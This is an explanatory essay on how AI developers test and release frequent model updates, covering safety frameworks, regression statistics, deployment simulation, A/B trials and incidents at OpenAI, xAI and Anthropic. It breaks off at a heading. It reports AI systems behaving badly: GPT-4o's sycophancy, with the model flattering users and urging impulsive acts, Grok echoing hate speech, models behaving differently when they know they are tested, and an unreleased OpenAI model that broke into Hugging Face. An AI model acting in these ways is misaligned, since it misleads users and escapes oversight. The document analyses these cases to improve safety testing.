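On June 26, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. It gave a small group of partners access through the API and its coding tool, Codex, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this arrangement while the two worked on a framework called for by an executive order that month. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems.

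Although the GPT-5.6 preview was a closed release, OpenAI published a system card and benchmark results in coding, biology and cybersecurity with the announcement, and promised further results at the wider release. It reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated attempts to find *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework.

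The older sense of "preview" partly survived. OpenAI wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still work normally, since its filters might block harmless requests or pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. The general release followed after 13 days, on July 9, when OpenAI began rolling out Sol in ChatGPT to paying subscribers, except those on Go, a cheaper plan (OpenAI, 2026). Thirteen days is enough time to adjust a filter that partners find too strict, but probably not enough to make and test deep changes to the model.

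Google did something similar with Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model. On September 30 it said it would give the model only to a restricted group for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On October 13, again after 13 days, Google made the model generally available and published prices and instructions for moving to it. Google did not explain in the changelog entry what had changed in the meantime. A two-week delay can still be useful if it gives defenders a head start on fixing weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that the developer found and removed a serious danger.

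For some models, restricted access may now be permanent. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it offered Mythos 5.2, with the same capabilities, only to organisations it had verified. OpenAI requires separate approval for models built for security testing and for biological research. Google's Fairwind programme gives a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. The software industry's sequence from preview to finished product doesn't describe these models well, because they may never become generally available.

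### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI said it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its most capable model, because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It has no entry in OpenAI's changelog, so programmers never got a public version to test.

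OpenAI continued the series after the decision, releasing GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It is unclear from the changelog whether 6.2 is a repaired 6.1 or a separate model, but outsiders can see the gap in the numbering. The case also suggests that a company releasing this often doesn't have to ship whatever it has ready. Frequent releases may even make it easier to hold one back, since a developer that expects another candidate within two months loses less by waiting. That is speculation from a single case, and the same schedule also gives the company less time to examine each candidate.

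### Why developers release early

Google has given the fullest explanation of its experimental releases. It says it uses them to collect feedback, get its latest work to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", and that what it learns shapes how it releases models more widely. OpenAI similarly invites developers to test its newest improvements through chat-latest.

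User feedback helps developers, who can't anticipate everything that customers will do with a model, and Google's response to complaints about wordy answers suggests that it listens. But feedback explains some releases better than others. Google released gemini-exp-1121 a week after gemini-exp-1114, which was hardly enough time to collect many reactions, train a model on them and check the result. The second version was more likely already in development. A week is still enough to compare how users receive two candidates.

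Google's third reason is unusually candid, because it implies that the release was partly an advertisement. Two years later, Google was using its finished models as advertisements too. Shao reports that the company had begun to cite the pace of Flash releases as evidence of progress in *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. Google said that long-running loops of AI agents had evaluated and refined the models behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. If so, faster releases could partly reflect faster research. They could also reflect the lower cost of changing a small model, or a wish to show progress while the flagship was late. The release dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

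### Whether major versions have disappeared

Although many releases now have decimal version numbers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still use a new whole number for what they present as a substantial advance. Anthropic reached its fifth generation in June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Google followed with Gemini 4 in the autumn.

Developers have mostly stopped releasing all the models in a generation at once. OpenAI did so as recently as August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5 in three sizes. It started GPT-6 with Astra alone and added Sol and Luna 19 days later. The first Terra model followed in late October, already numbered 6.1. Google made the four Gemini 4 models generally available on four separate days between October 13 and November 18. Anthropic spread the releases of Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 over more than six weeks, and its small Haiku line skipped from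 4.5 to 5.5.

A developer may retire the first model of a generation before the generation is complete. On October 13, Google called Gemini 4 Argon its most capable model, and four weeks later it called Gemini 4 Carbon its most capable reasoning model. By December 1, less than two weeks after the fourth Gemini 4 model appeared, it had announced Argon's retirement. Anyone evaluating "Gemini 4" that autumn would have had to choose which model to test and finish before Google replaced it.

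## Testing before release when the model changes every few weeks

OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, but its updates to GPT-5 came out as little as 28 days apart. A company on that schedule can't do six months of safety work for every update, so it has to decide whether each one needs the full set of dangerous-capability tests, a short automated set, or none.

Developers set their own testing rules in *safety frameworks*, public documents that link dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, to tests and safeguards. METR, a research group that grew out of ARC's testing team, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed an evaluation frequency for nine of them. The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI.

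### How an update gets its tests

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest procedure. When Google finishes another round of post-training on a Gemini model it already sells, for example, its staff start with a short check called the "material capability change assessment". They compare the new version's origin, size, general benchmark scores and the kinds of data it handles with those of the last checkpoint that went through the full tests, which may be several versions back. If they find no meaningful new abilities, the update needs no further testing under the framework.

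If the new version is clearly more capable, Google asks whether the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. It may run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this point to confirm that the model is still below its framework's thresholds. Google repeats the full assessment only if the improvement is material and could undermine those reasons.

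A new frontier model normally gets the full assessment before its first release outside the company. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power and measure how close it comes to capability levels at which it could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. They test for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI research that moves too fast for people to manage. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn if a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment.

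This margin is the main justification for skipping tests. If a model scored far below every threshold in March, a modest improvement in April is very unlikely to have made it dangerous. The justification weakens as models approach the thresholds, and by 2026 some had reached them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level.

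Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. A limited preview can therefore come before the full assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". They also include any major change in how people can use an old model, such as publishing its weights.

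That last example is a little circular, since OpenAI has to test an update to learn that its abilities have increased unexpectedly. The framework doesn't specify the test for an update that everyone assumes is minor. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in its abilities. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

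Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to measure what a determined attacker might extract from it. The advisory group reviews the results and can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which can involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. An update covered by the framework can therefore get only the automated tests if its scores are low enough.

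In its framework, OpenAI gives more frequent releases as a reason for using tests that scale, with occasional deep dives to check that the automated results are sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the change followed reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation makes it easy to test every version, but the tests measure proxies for danger and can miss a failure nobody has written a test for.

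Anthropic has largely separated its main risk analysis from individual releases. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

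These rules govern published analysis and mostly let Anthropic choose the tests for each update, though it still issues system cards with its releases. In 2026 the company released models once every 23 days on average, so four to eight release days would fall between two Risk Reports. That is reasonable if the new models closely resemble the old ones, but the policy relies on Anthropic to notice when they don't.

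### From numbers to judgement

The companies' earlier rules set numerical thresholds for testing, based on *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for algorithmic improvements. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and from October 2024 it also required a comprehensive assessment once six months of post-training and similar improvements had accumulated.

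Anthropic originally set the interval at three months, and missed that deadline by three days in 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company moved to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to bring out everything a model can do. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Without these, a model can look weaker, and so safer, than it is. These lapses show that a strict timetable doesn't guarantee a good test, though the company judged that the risk from them was minimal.

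Training compute also became a worse guide to capability as more of the improvement came from other sources. The current rules are based on whether the model is more capable, which is the right test. But "material", "significant" and "plausible" leave more room for dispute than "fourfold", especially the week before a launch, and the company makes the final decision itself. This makes the new rules weaker commitments than the old ones.

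In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling it out took more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

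Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the same month. The older version let the company deploy a model if it was far enough from the capability thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed they were sufficient. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a pause by one company could let the least careful developers set the pace.

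The frameworks now change nearly as often as the models. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the May version revised the rule for analysing individual models between reports. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, but in September it was still using the existing one to rate Astra.

All these triggers are based on increases in dangerous capability. A model that becomes less safe without becoming more capable, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, may not activate any of them. Developers need ordinary regression tests to catch this kind of change.

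### How small falls add up

Suppose a developer has a set of test prompts and counts how often the model answers safely. The current version does so 95% of the time, and the true rate for the candidate is 93%. To detect this difference reliably, the developer needs far more prompts than most people would guess. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

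where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of safe answers. At 5% significance, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. At 80% power, it finds a real fall of this size four times in five, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. The result is about 2,200 prompts per version. Because the difference is squared in the formula, a fall of one point, from 95% to 94%, would take about 8,200.

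Now suppose the developer tests each version on only 500 fresh prompts in each comparison, and each of five updates lowers the true rate by two points. The table gives the chance of detecting a fall for each older version the developer might compare against.

| Update | True rate of safe answers | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 27% | 27% |
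| 2 | 91% | 21% | 70% |
| 3 | 89% | 18% | 94% |
| 4 | 87% | 16% | 99% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | Over 99.9% |

A developer who compares each update only with the previous one has about a one in three chance of missing all five declines in safety. Unsafe answers would then have tripled, from 5% to 15%, even though every update had passed its test. If the developer instead compares each update with the original version, the gap grows at each step, and the developer will very probably detect it by the third update using the same 500 prompts.

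Larger tests help too. With 2,200 prompts per version, the chance of missing all five declines is below 1%, even when the developer compares each version only with the previous one. But larger tests don't solve the problem if the team notices a two-point decline and accepts it in exchange for better coding, because the next team can do the same from a lower starting point. A fixed baseline, or a minimum score for every release, forces someone to look at the total decline.

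Google's short check compares a new version's capabilities with those of the last version that had a full assessment. The developer also keeps the old weights, so it can run new test prompts on both the original version and the candidate.

Test prompts can leak into training data, which makes later versions look better than they are. A good average can also hide a serious fault. If prompts about self-harm make up 5% of a test, a 40-point fall in that category lowers the overall score by only two points. To catch the fall quickly, the developer needs to score that category separately and have enough prompts in it. But making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, which is about 23% for five independent tests at 5% significance.

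### Replaying old conversations

Prompts that testers write by hand are often deliberately difficult or hostile, so they can't show how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a method called Deployment Simulation to estimate this before release. As OpenAI describes it, researchers take recent conversations, remove the older model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one. They search the new replies for unwanted behaviour, including kinds they hadn't anticipated, and estimate how often each will occur. After release, they measure the same rates in real traffic to check their estimates.

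Realistic prompts also reduce *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on the method, reports that models showed this awareness about as often in the simulation as in real use, which was not the case in traditional evaluations. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes an extension of the method to coding agents, in which the responses of their tools are also simulated.

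The forecasts are useful but rough. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI model failures* gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted a fault in 10 of every 100,000 messages, the true figure would be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. The paper reports that the method did substantially better than simpler forecasts for problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

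By that standard, the two-point fall in the earlier example is small, since unsafe answers rise from 5% to 7%, a factor of 1.4. The simulation might still detect it, because an error that affects both versions equally would cancel out in a comparison. But OpenAI would need a fixed baseline, because if it compared each candidate only with the model currently in use, it could miss a slow decline, whether the test conversations were real or invented.

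According to The Daily Pac, the lowest rate the method can detect is one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that rate could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages, and even one occurrence could be serious if the model helped someone attack a power grid. In the post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which shares the paper's title, the researchers present the simulation as an addition to targeted tests and *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail.

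Old conversations also come from people who were using an old model. If a new version is much better at finding security flaws, it will attract people who had no reason to use its predecessor. The simulation replaces the model's reply within an existing conversation, so it gives little evidence of what users would have written next. It could easily miss a fault that develops over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on a flattering chatbot.

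Outsiders generally can't repeat the exercise because the conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about its models often rests on data that only the developer has, and it has tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could substitute for that data. With a public collection, independent researchers could use the method, but the conversations will never exactly match those of any one company's current users.

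### What outside testers receive

Outside testers depend on the developer for access as well as data. Under its framework, OpenAI works with third parties on capability tests if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The framework doesn't guarantee testers a minimum testing period or access to the final checkpoint. Google similarly involves outsiders "where appropriate".

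OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, shows how little time testers can have. Shortly before the launch, the Financial Times reported that some had less than a week for their safety checks. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software, and that o3 would probably have performed better with more effort. Its results were therefore closer to a minimum estimate of o3's abilities than to an upper limit. The Financial Times also reported that safety tests were commonly run on earlier checkpoints instead of the final models. OpenAI replied that these were "basically identical" to what it launched. Testers can't confirm this without access to both versions, though it may well be true.

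For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI reported "extensive" red-teaming by outside experts, in addition to several weeks of its own attacks on the safeguards. In its announcement, it did not name the testers, identify the checkpoint they used or say how long they had access. The outside testing continued during the 13-day limited preview, after selected partners had started using the model but before general release.

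OpenAI also planned to adjust its filters in response to the preview, so an attack that failed against the June safeguards might work against looser ones in July. It said it would keep reproducing newly discovered attacks and add them to its regular tests, which reduces that risk for known attacks.

Anthropic offers outsiders a different role, reviewing its reasoning about risk. Under the 2026 policy, a reviewer receives a Risk Report with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks for a public commentary within 30 days. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important, although its oversight trust can also request one. The report may describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would probably have released another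 model before the reviewer finished.

Government testers face the same pace. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on three years of testing frontier models. The institute concludes that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, particularly because risks now emerge during development. It wants to help the industry agree on better practice, not to impose requirements.

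### Whether small steps are safer

Some developers consider frequent releases a safety measure. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which developers learn from "iterative deployment" as well as from theory. No laboratory test reproduces everything that millions of users will do, so some faults will appear only after release. If an update is small, engineers have fewer possible causes to examine, and a company that hosts the model can restore the previous version within hours. Releasing a year of changes in one update exposes everyone to all the new faults at once, and the company then has to work out which change caused each fault.

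This argument is strong when applied to ordinary faults. If a new version writes answers that are too long or breaks a customer's code, users complain and the company reverts the change, with little lasting damage.

Small steps are harder to measure, though. By the formula above, halving the size of a fall roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. A developer who splits one ten-point fall into five two-point falls makes each one easier to reverse but much harder to detect. Users may also miss a gradual decline, especially if they never see the versions side by side. The benefit of small steps therefore depends on someone comparing new versions with a fixed baseline.

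The more serious objection is that some harms can't be reversed. One of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which capabilities to track is that the harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. If even a seemingly small update leads a model to give someone a workable method for making a pathogen, restoring last week's version won't take the method back.

Gradual progress still has some value against severe risks. A developer that tests a model every few weeks gets several measurements as the model approaches a dangerous threshold, whereas a single large jump could take the model from well below the threshold to well above it. But the developer can get this benefit by testing checkpoints internally, without releasing them. For these risks, the argument for small steps mostly supports frequent testing and only weakly supports frequent release.

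One of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so even a long wait before release would not have prevented it. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI then required monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for all models at least as capable as Sol. The system checks every token the model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and uses roughly 20% more computation. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Developers make the same kind of estimate when they decide that an update is too minor for the full tests.

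## Updates whose faults were found on live users

Developers also try new versions on people who already use the product, often without telling them. These trials can reveal faults that earlier tests missed.

### How a live trial works

Developers usually test an update on live users with an *A/B test*, which web companies have long used to compare page designs. Software randomly assigns some users to keep the current model and others to get the candidate. The developer then compares how often each group presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, how much people use the product, and which answer they prefer when shown two side by side. If the candidate does well, the developer gives it to a growing share of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then everyone.

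Random assignment makes the comparison fair because two large random groups should differ only in the model they use, whereas volunteers would mostly be enthusiasts. A live trial also tests the whole product, including the system prompt, filters and servers, on the real mix of users' questions.

A test on live users can be very precise. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose OpenAI gave a candidate to 1% of them, compared that group with an equally large one on the old model, and recorded one yes-or-no result per person. By the formula in the previous section, it could reliably detect a change of about 0.09 percentage points in a rate near 50%. The 2,200 prompts in that section's example were only enough to detect a fall of about two points.

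A thumbs-up only records that someone liked an answer at the time. People may well approve of a confident but wrong answer if they can't check it, and a trial of a week or two can't show how a model affects someone who confides in it for months.

As in offline tests, averages can hide rare harms. Suppose users prefer the candidate in 55% of ordinary conversations, but it encourages someone to do something dangerous in one conversation in a thousand. Even if all of those users voted against it, its overall score would fall by only about 0.06 percentage points. Some of them would probably vote for it, because it told them what they wanted to hear.

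### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o powered most ChatGPT conversations in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, all released under the same name. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate and evaluated it.

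Part of this training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals included correctness, safety, whether users liked the answer, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Adding a new signal reduces the influence of the others.

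The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

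Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users regardless of merit. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people judging it instead of giving better answers. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

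The candidate had passed OpenAI's checks. It generally did well on *offline evaluations* (fixed sets of test prompts), including those for behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, plus answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.

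OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because one of the measures was thumbs ratings, which the company had just trained the model to improve. The tests were therefore partly a check that the training had worked, and even a larger trial could not have shown whether higher ratings were a good goal.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. Nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of the launch process.

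OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on the subject. He found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI had good numbers and launched the update despite its testers' vague unease, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because people who examine every new version for hours probably often find something slightly off, and a company that cancelled every such launch would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed a routine personality update for a week while someone worked out what the testers had noticed.

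The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Over the weekend OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

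OpenAI reversed the update quickly, but it had expanded the release from the first users to all users in about a day, which left almost no time to notice a fault while it affected only a few. After a full release, users can also provide evidence that ratings don't capture by describing what bothers them and posting alarming conversations publicly, and a single clear example can be more informative than a small change in an average.

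In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it added that testers had expressed doubts and that it had decided to launch despite them.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who wanted to give feedback. It said it had not announced the April update because it expected subtle effects, and that it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

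OpenAI kept its most specific promise within months. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes training the model against sycophancy and measuring the behaviour on fixed prompts and in early A/B tests. An A/B test that scores answers for sycophancy can detect the sycophancy that the April trial missed. Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, has since extended the search to faults nobody had predicted.

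Outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester's unease is now enough to stop an update, because companies rarely announce the updates they drop. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but that is little evidence of how it would treat a minor update with an unpleasant personality.

### Grok 4.1's unannounced trial

xAI ran a longer and more gradual trial before it announced Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company conducted a "silent rollout" from November 1 to 14, sending a growing share of traffic on its website, its mobile apps and X to preliminary versions of the model. During those two weeks it ran continuous blind comparisons between pairs of answers, and the new model won 64.78% of the time against the one it was replacing.

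xAI tested for two weeks, which gave it more time to notice problems than OpenAI had allowed itself in April. The margin was also large, at nearly two wins in every three comparisons. But xAI didn't publish the number of comparisons or say who judged them, and because it used several preliminary builds, readers can't tell how much of the testing applied to the final version.

The result is also ambiguous in the same way as the GPT-4o trial. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to improve its style, personality and helpfulness, using other AI models to score the answers. Its announcement gives the example of a user who misses their cat. The old model offers brief condolences and asks for a favourite memory, while the new one writes at length about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep. Many people would prefer the second answer, and it may well be better. But people might also prefer a model that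 is too eager to please, and a preference score can't distinguish that from a better model.

xAI did measure something less dependent on taste. It checked factual claims in answers to a sample of real users' questions, and reported significantly fewer errors than with its earlier fast model. A sycophancy score on the same kind of sample would have been a useful addition to the headline figure.

The secrecy is hard to justify on scientific grounds. In a blind comparison, people must not know which model wrote an answer, but they can know that a trial is under way, as patients in drug trials do. An announcement might have changed how some people used Grok, but it would also have helped anyone who noticed odd answers in early November work out why.

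### Grok's system prompts

Changes to Grok's system prompt had already caused three incidents earlier that year. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompt. Making the prompt public did help, but xAI had still let one person change the product without approval.

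On May 14, Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that there was a review process this time, but whoever made the change got around it. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add further checks, and have staff watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

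The "MechaHitler" episode came less than eight weeks later. Engadget reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. Engineers experimented with removing parts of the prompt and traced the behaviour to a few lines. These included instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to prioritise matching a thread's tone, including any hate speech, over its other values.

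The cause was different from GPT-4o's, but in both cases the model went along with users when it should have pushed back. In a letter to US lawmakers quoted by Jewish Insider, xAI said it had added tests before release and repeated that the model itself had not changed. Testing the underlying model alone would therefore have missed the fault. To catch it, xAI would have had to test the complete chatbot on hostile threads after the July 7 update.

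None of the three changes went through a live trial with a randomly chosen group of users and a comparison group. OpenAI used a prompt edit for its emergency repair of GPT-4o because prompts are quick to change, but that speed also lets a mistake reach every user within minutes. Testing even small prompt changes on a fraction of traffic first would have limited the damage.

The company also decides what counts as a mistake. The Decoder was sceptical of xAI's apology, noting that the revised prompt still included instructions for Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media are biased.

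### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the model. It had not changed the model's weights or prompt. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the faults.

| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
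| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers from servers configured for a coming version that could take in longer texts | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change on September 4 for Haiku and September 12 for Opus 3 |

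The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

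The compiler bug existed before users complained, but a workaround that Anthropic's engineers added for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide it. They removed the workaround the following August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

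Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules were another obstacle, since they limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback (Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

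Many users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately cutting quality to save computing power. The company denied ever doing this in response to demand or server load. Outsiders can't fully verify the denial, but it is credible because the company's explanation is specific and it published code that reproduces the compiler bug.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought the company was relying too heavily on broad evaluations and lacked *unit tests*, small automatic checks that each part of a program works. Checking that the software never discards the most likely word would take far less work than inferring the fault from the quality of whole answers, but such a check might have missed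 a bug that disappeared under inspection.

A similar episode the following spring suggests that the new tests still had gaps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, again without any change to the models:

- On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the change and the company reversed it on April 7.
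- On March 26 it introduced a feature that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the feature cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

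The bug in the second change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Unrelated internal experiments hid it from the engineers, who often ran a slightly different program from their customers. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version, and promised gradual rollouts and longer observation periods for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

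### What live trials can replace

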